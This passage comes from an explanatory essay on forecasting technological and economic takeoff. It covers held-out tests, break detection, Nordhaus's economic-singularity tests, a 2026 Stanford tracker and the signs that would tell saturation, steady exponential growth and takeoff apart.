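With the ten measurements described earlier, each typically wrong by 10%, this test would select the logistic curve roughly a quarter of the time when growth has reached a tenth of the ceiling, about 60% of the time at a quarter of the ceiling, and almost always at half. More measurements or smaller errors would make the ceiling detectable sooner. However, the test can rank only the curves included in the comparison, and two curves that agree over the whole record will get similar scores even if one of them later explodes.

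Another method is to hide the most recent data, fit each curve to the rest and see which one predicts the hidden part best. This automatically penalises needless complexity, because a curve that fits random errors usually predicts badly. In the saturating series above, an exponential fitted through the first and fourth levels predicts 264 for the fifth, 9% too high. In the exploding series, an exponential fitted the same way predicts 401, 15% too low.

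A single miss of that size could be bad luck if the data are noisy, but several misses in the same direction suggest that the curve has the wrong shape. METR's time horizons, for example, have risen well above the exponential that fitted them in March 2025. A successful prediction is less informative than a miss, because a curve can predict the hidden data well and still fail later.

Growth may also change suddenly. To look for a break, a forecaster takes each possible date in turn and fits one exponential to the data before it and another to the data after it. The best-fitting date will look like strong evidence of a break even in data without one, because the search selected it for its fit. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but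 still well above 5%. Forecasters therefore need a stricter threshold for the best of many dates than for a date chosen in advance. Recent breaks are the hardest to confirm, since few measurements come after them.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed using data on the whole economy to test whether progress in computing was about to cause a sharp rise in economic growth. He revised the paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021.

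Nordhaus observes that fast progress in computers does not guarantee fast economic growth, because people also need food, energy and materials. Growth depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If computers become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by raising the number of computers per worker by more than 1%, the elasticity is above 1.

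When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly eventually hold back the whole economy, and computers receive a shrinking share of income. When it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. When it is above 1, computers and software take over more and more of production. Once they do nearly all of it, Nordhaus's model gives a growth rate of

h + Be^(ht)

where h is the rate at which information technology improves and B depends on how much people save and how productive their capital is. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, so output grows doubly exponentially. Nordhaus calls this a singularity, although output in his model stays finite on every date. As a practical threshold he uses economic growth of 20% a year.

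Nordhaus (2017) simulates an economy in which the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and information technology improves by 10% a year. Growth stays moderate for decades, then becomes enormous after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when owners of capital receive about 80% of all income. Wages also rise very fast, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, so rising wages would not be evidence against this kind of takeoff.

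Consumer demand could also raise growth if people spent a larger share of their money on goods whose production improves quickly. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1% a year. He then applied six tests to production, again with American data.

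| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | an elasticity close to 1, with too much error to tell which side it is on | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | a rise of nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive |
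| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | negative |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | a slow rise, mostly from software and other intellectual property | positive |
| Unmeasured progress in computing raises productivity in other industries | no broad acceleration up to 2014 | negative |

The sixth test addresses the common objection that official statistics miss much of the benefit of digital technology. If computers were improving far faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them should appear to produce more from the same measured inputs. Nordhaus found no general sign of this.

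He also estimated how long the two positive trends would take to reach the levels in his simulation. At its recent pace, capital's share of income would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology would need more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He concluded in 2015 that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the journal version (Nordhaus 2021).

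Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no economic takeoff was under way by the mid-2010s, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century. Both dates assume that the trends continue at a steady pace, while the hypothesis he is testing predicts that they speed up. The elasticity could also change as machines learn new tasks, and Nordhaus sees no reason for it to stay constant. In the same year that the journal version appeared, Davidson found that economic extrapolation gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century.

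### Later readings of the economic signs

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates and extends Nordhaus's tests every month. It keeps the tests for productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. It drops the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because researchers lack regular, reliable estimates of either. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which might rise early in a takeoff and then fall as each machine produces more.

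The added indicators include interest rates, which should rise before a boom because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand more. Another indicator is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% for electronics, machines could in principle make more machines without human labour.

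The edition of 1 July 2026 rates the 12 indicators as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence of transformation | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth in output, total productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the supply chain, in electronics and in the industry where it is highest |

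The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It rates each indicator by comparing recent data with simulations in which the indicator stays around its 2010 level. A reading above 80% of the simulated outcomes counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong. Six indicators rated as mild or strong in July, whereas two or three of 12 unchanged indicators would do so at any time by chance alone.

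The two strong ratings don't necessarily indicate acceleration, because the lab's method holds the expected level flat after 2010. A long upward trend can earn a strong rating just by continuing, which is what the lab describes in both cases. The growth rates of output and productivity test for takeoff more directly, and all of them are rated neutral.

Ratings near a threshold can change quickly. An earlier edition of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated real interest rates as neutral, although the comment on them was the same as in the July edition.

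Some analysts see a stronger effect in particular industries. In a February article on claims of a US productivity revival, Fortune (2026) cited Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter while employment there fell. He concluded that AI was contributing a great deal to productivity growth. This is compatible with the neutral national figures, because one industry can change quickly without much effect on the total. If the change is the start of something larger, it should spread to industries that use AI but don't produce it.

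National statistics will probably be late to show a takeoff. If AI began to accelerate its own development, the first effects would appear inside a few laboratories, and months or years could pass before new products changed the output of the whole economy.

### Why measured returns cannot settle the question

Even a perfect measurement of how the speed of AI progress depends on AI capability would not show whether growth would become singular. Ord points out that the blow-up condition depends on the whole range of capability up to infinity, while any measurement covers only a finite part of it.

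For example, r might be 1.2 at every level measured so far, up to a thousand times the starting level, and then fall to 0.9. The record would look exactly like the beginning of a hyperbola, but no singularity would follow. r could also be 0.9 over the measured range and 1.2 above it, and then an explosion would follow a long period of diminishing returns.

If r can vary with A, keeping it above 1 at every level does not guarantee that growth becomes singular. For example, when the speed of growth is A log A, growth is doubly exponential but never singular, even though the effective value of r is always above 1. That value, the percentage rise in speed for a 1% rise in A, is 1 + 1/log A. If the speed is A (log A)² instead, growth is singular and the effective value is 1 + 2/log A. When A is one million, the two values are 1.07 and 1.14. Existing estimates of returns in software research have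 errors far larger than this difference.

Ord still treats measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He recommends also asking how the returns have changed over time, and how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. Those questions are about the causes of growth, which a curve fitted to the results leaves out.

Suppose two chip industries have both doubled their chips' efficiency every two years. In industry A, each doubling takes the same 10,000 researchers. In industry B, each doubling takes twice as many researchers as the last, and the industry has always been able to hire them. Their efficiency charts would be identical, so telling the two apart requires looking at the causes of growth.

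| What happens next | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| The number of researchers stays fixed | doubling every 2 years continues | doublings take 4 years, then 8, then 16 |
| AI does the research, and AI labour doubles with efficiency | doublings take 1 year, then 6 months, then 3 | doubling every 2 years continues |

The same past growth could lead to a slowdown, continued exponential growth or an explosion, depending on how much research each doubling needs and who does it. Staffing records would be far more useful for telling these apart than the efficiency chart, which can't show which will happen even if the curves fitted to it are penalized for extra parameters or tested on held-out data.

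### Signs to watch

An AI company could track research effort by recording how many people worked on each improvement and how much computing power they and their AI systems used. It would need to count both because a firm can use fewer people per doubling by buying more chips. If growth speeds up and budgets grow equally fast, that suggests money is driving the change.

The time between model generations means little without the gain from each generation. If a laboratory released models twice as often but each improved half as much, progress would be no faster. Similarly, the share of work that AI does is informative only if the work measured includes the slow steps.

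A nearby ceiling is a stronger sign of saturation if no successor technology is almost ready.

The following table shows what each sign would look like on the three paths. Most signs could also change for unrelated reasons, so agreement among several is better evidence than a large change in one.

| Sign | Saturation | Steady exponential growth | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth rate | falls as capacity rises, and heads towards zero | stays about the same as capacity rises | rises as capacity rises, and by more than extra spending explains |
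| Generation time | stays the same or lengthens, while each generation brings a smaller percentage gain | stays the same, with a constant percentage gain | shrinks without a matching fall in the gain, or stays the same while the percentage gain grows |
| Research inputs per doubling | rise faster than people, money and computing power can | rise no faster than the supply of those inputs | rise more slowly than the supply of AI labour, or fall |
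| Share of the improvement loop that AI runs | stalls, or rises without speeding up the whole cycle | rises just fast enough to offset harder problems | approaches 100%, including the slowest steps |
| Distance to known ceilings | a few doublings, with no successor technology ready | many doublings, or successors that arrive in time | many doublings at first, which growth then uses up at an increasing rate |
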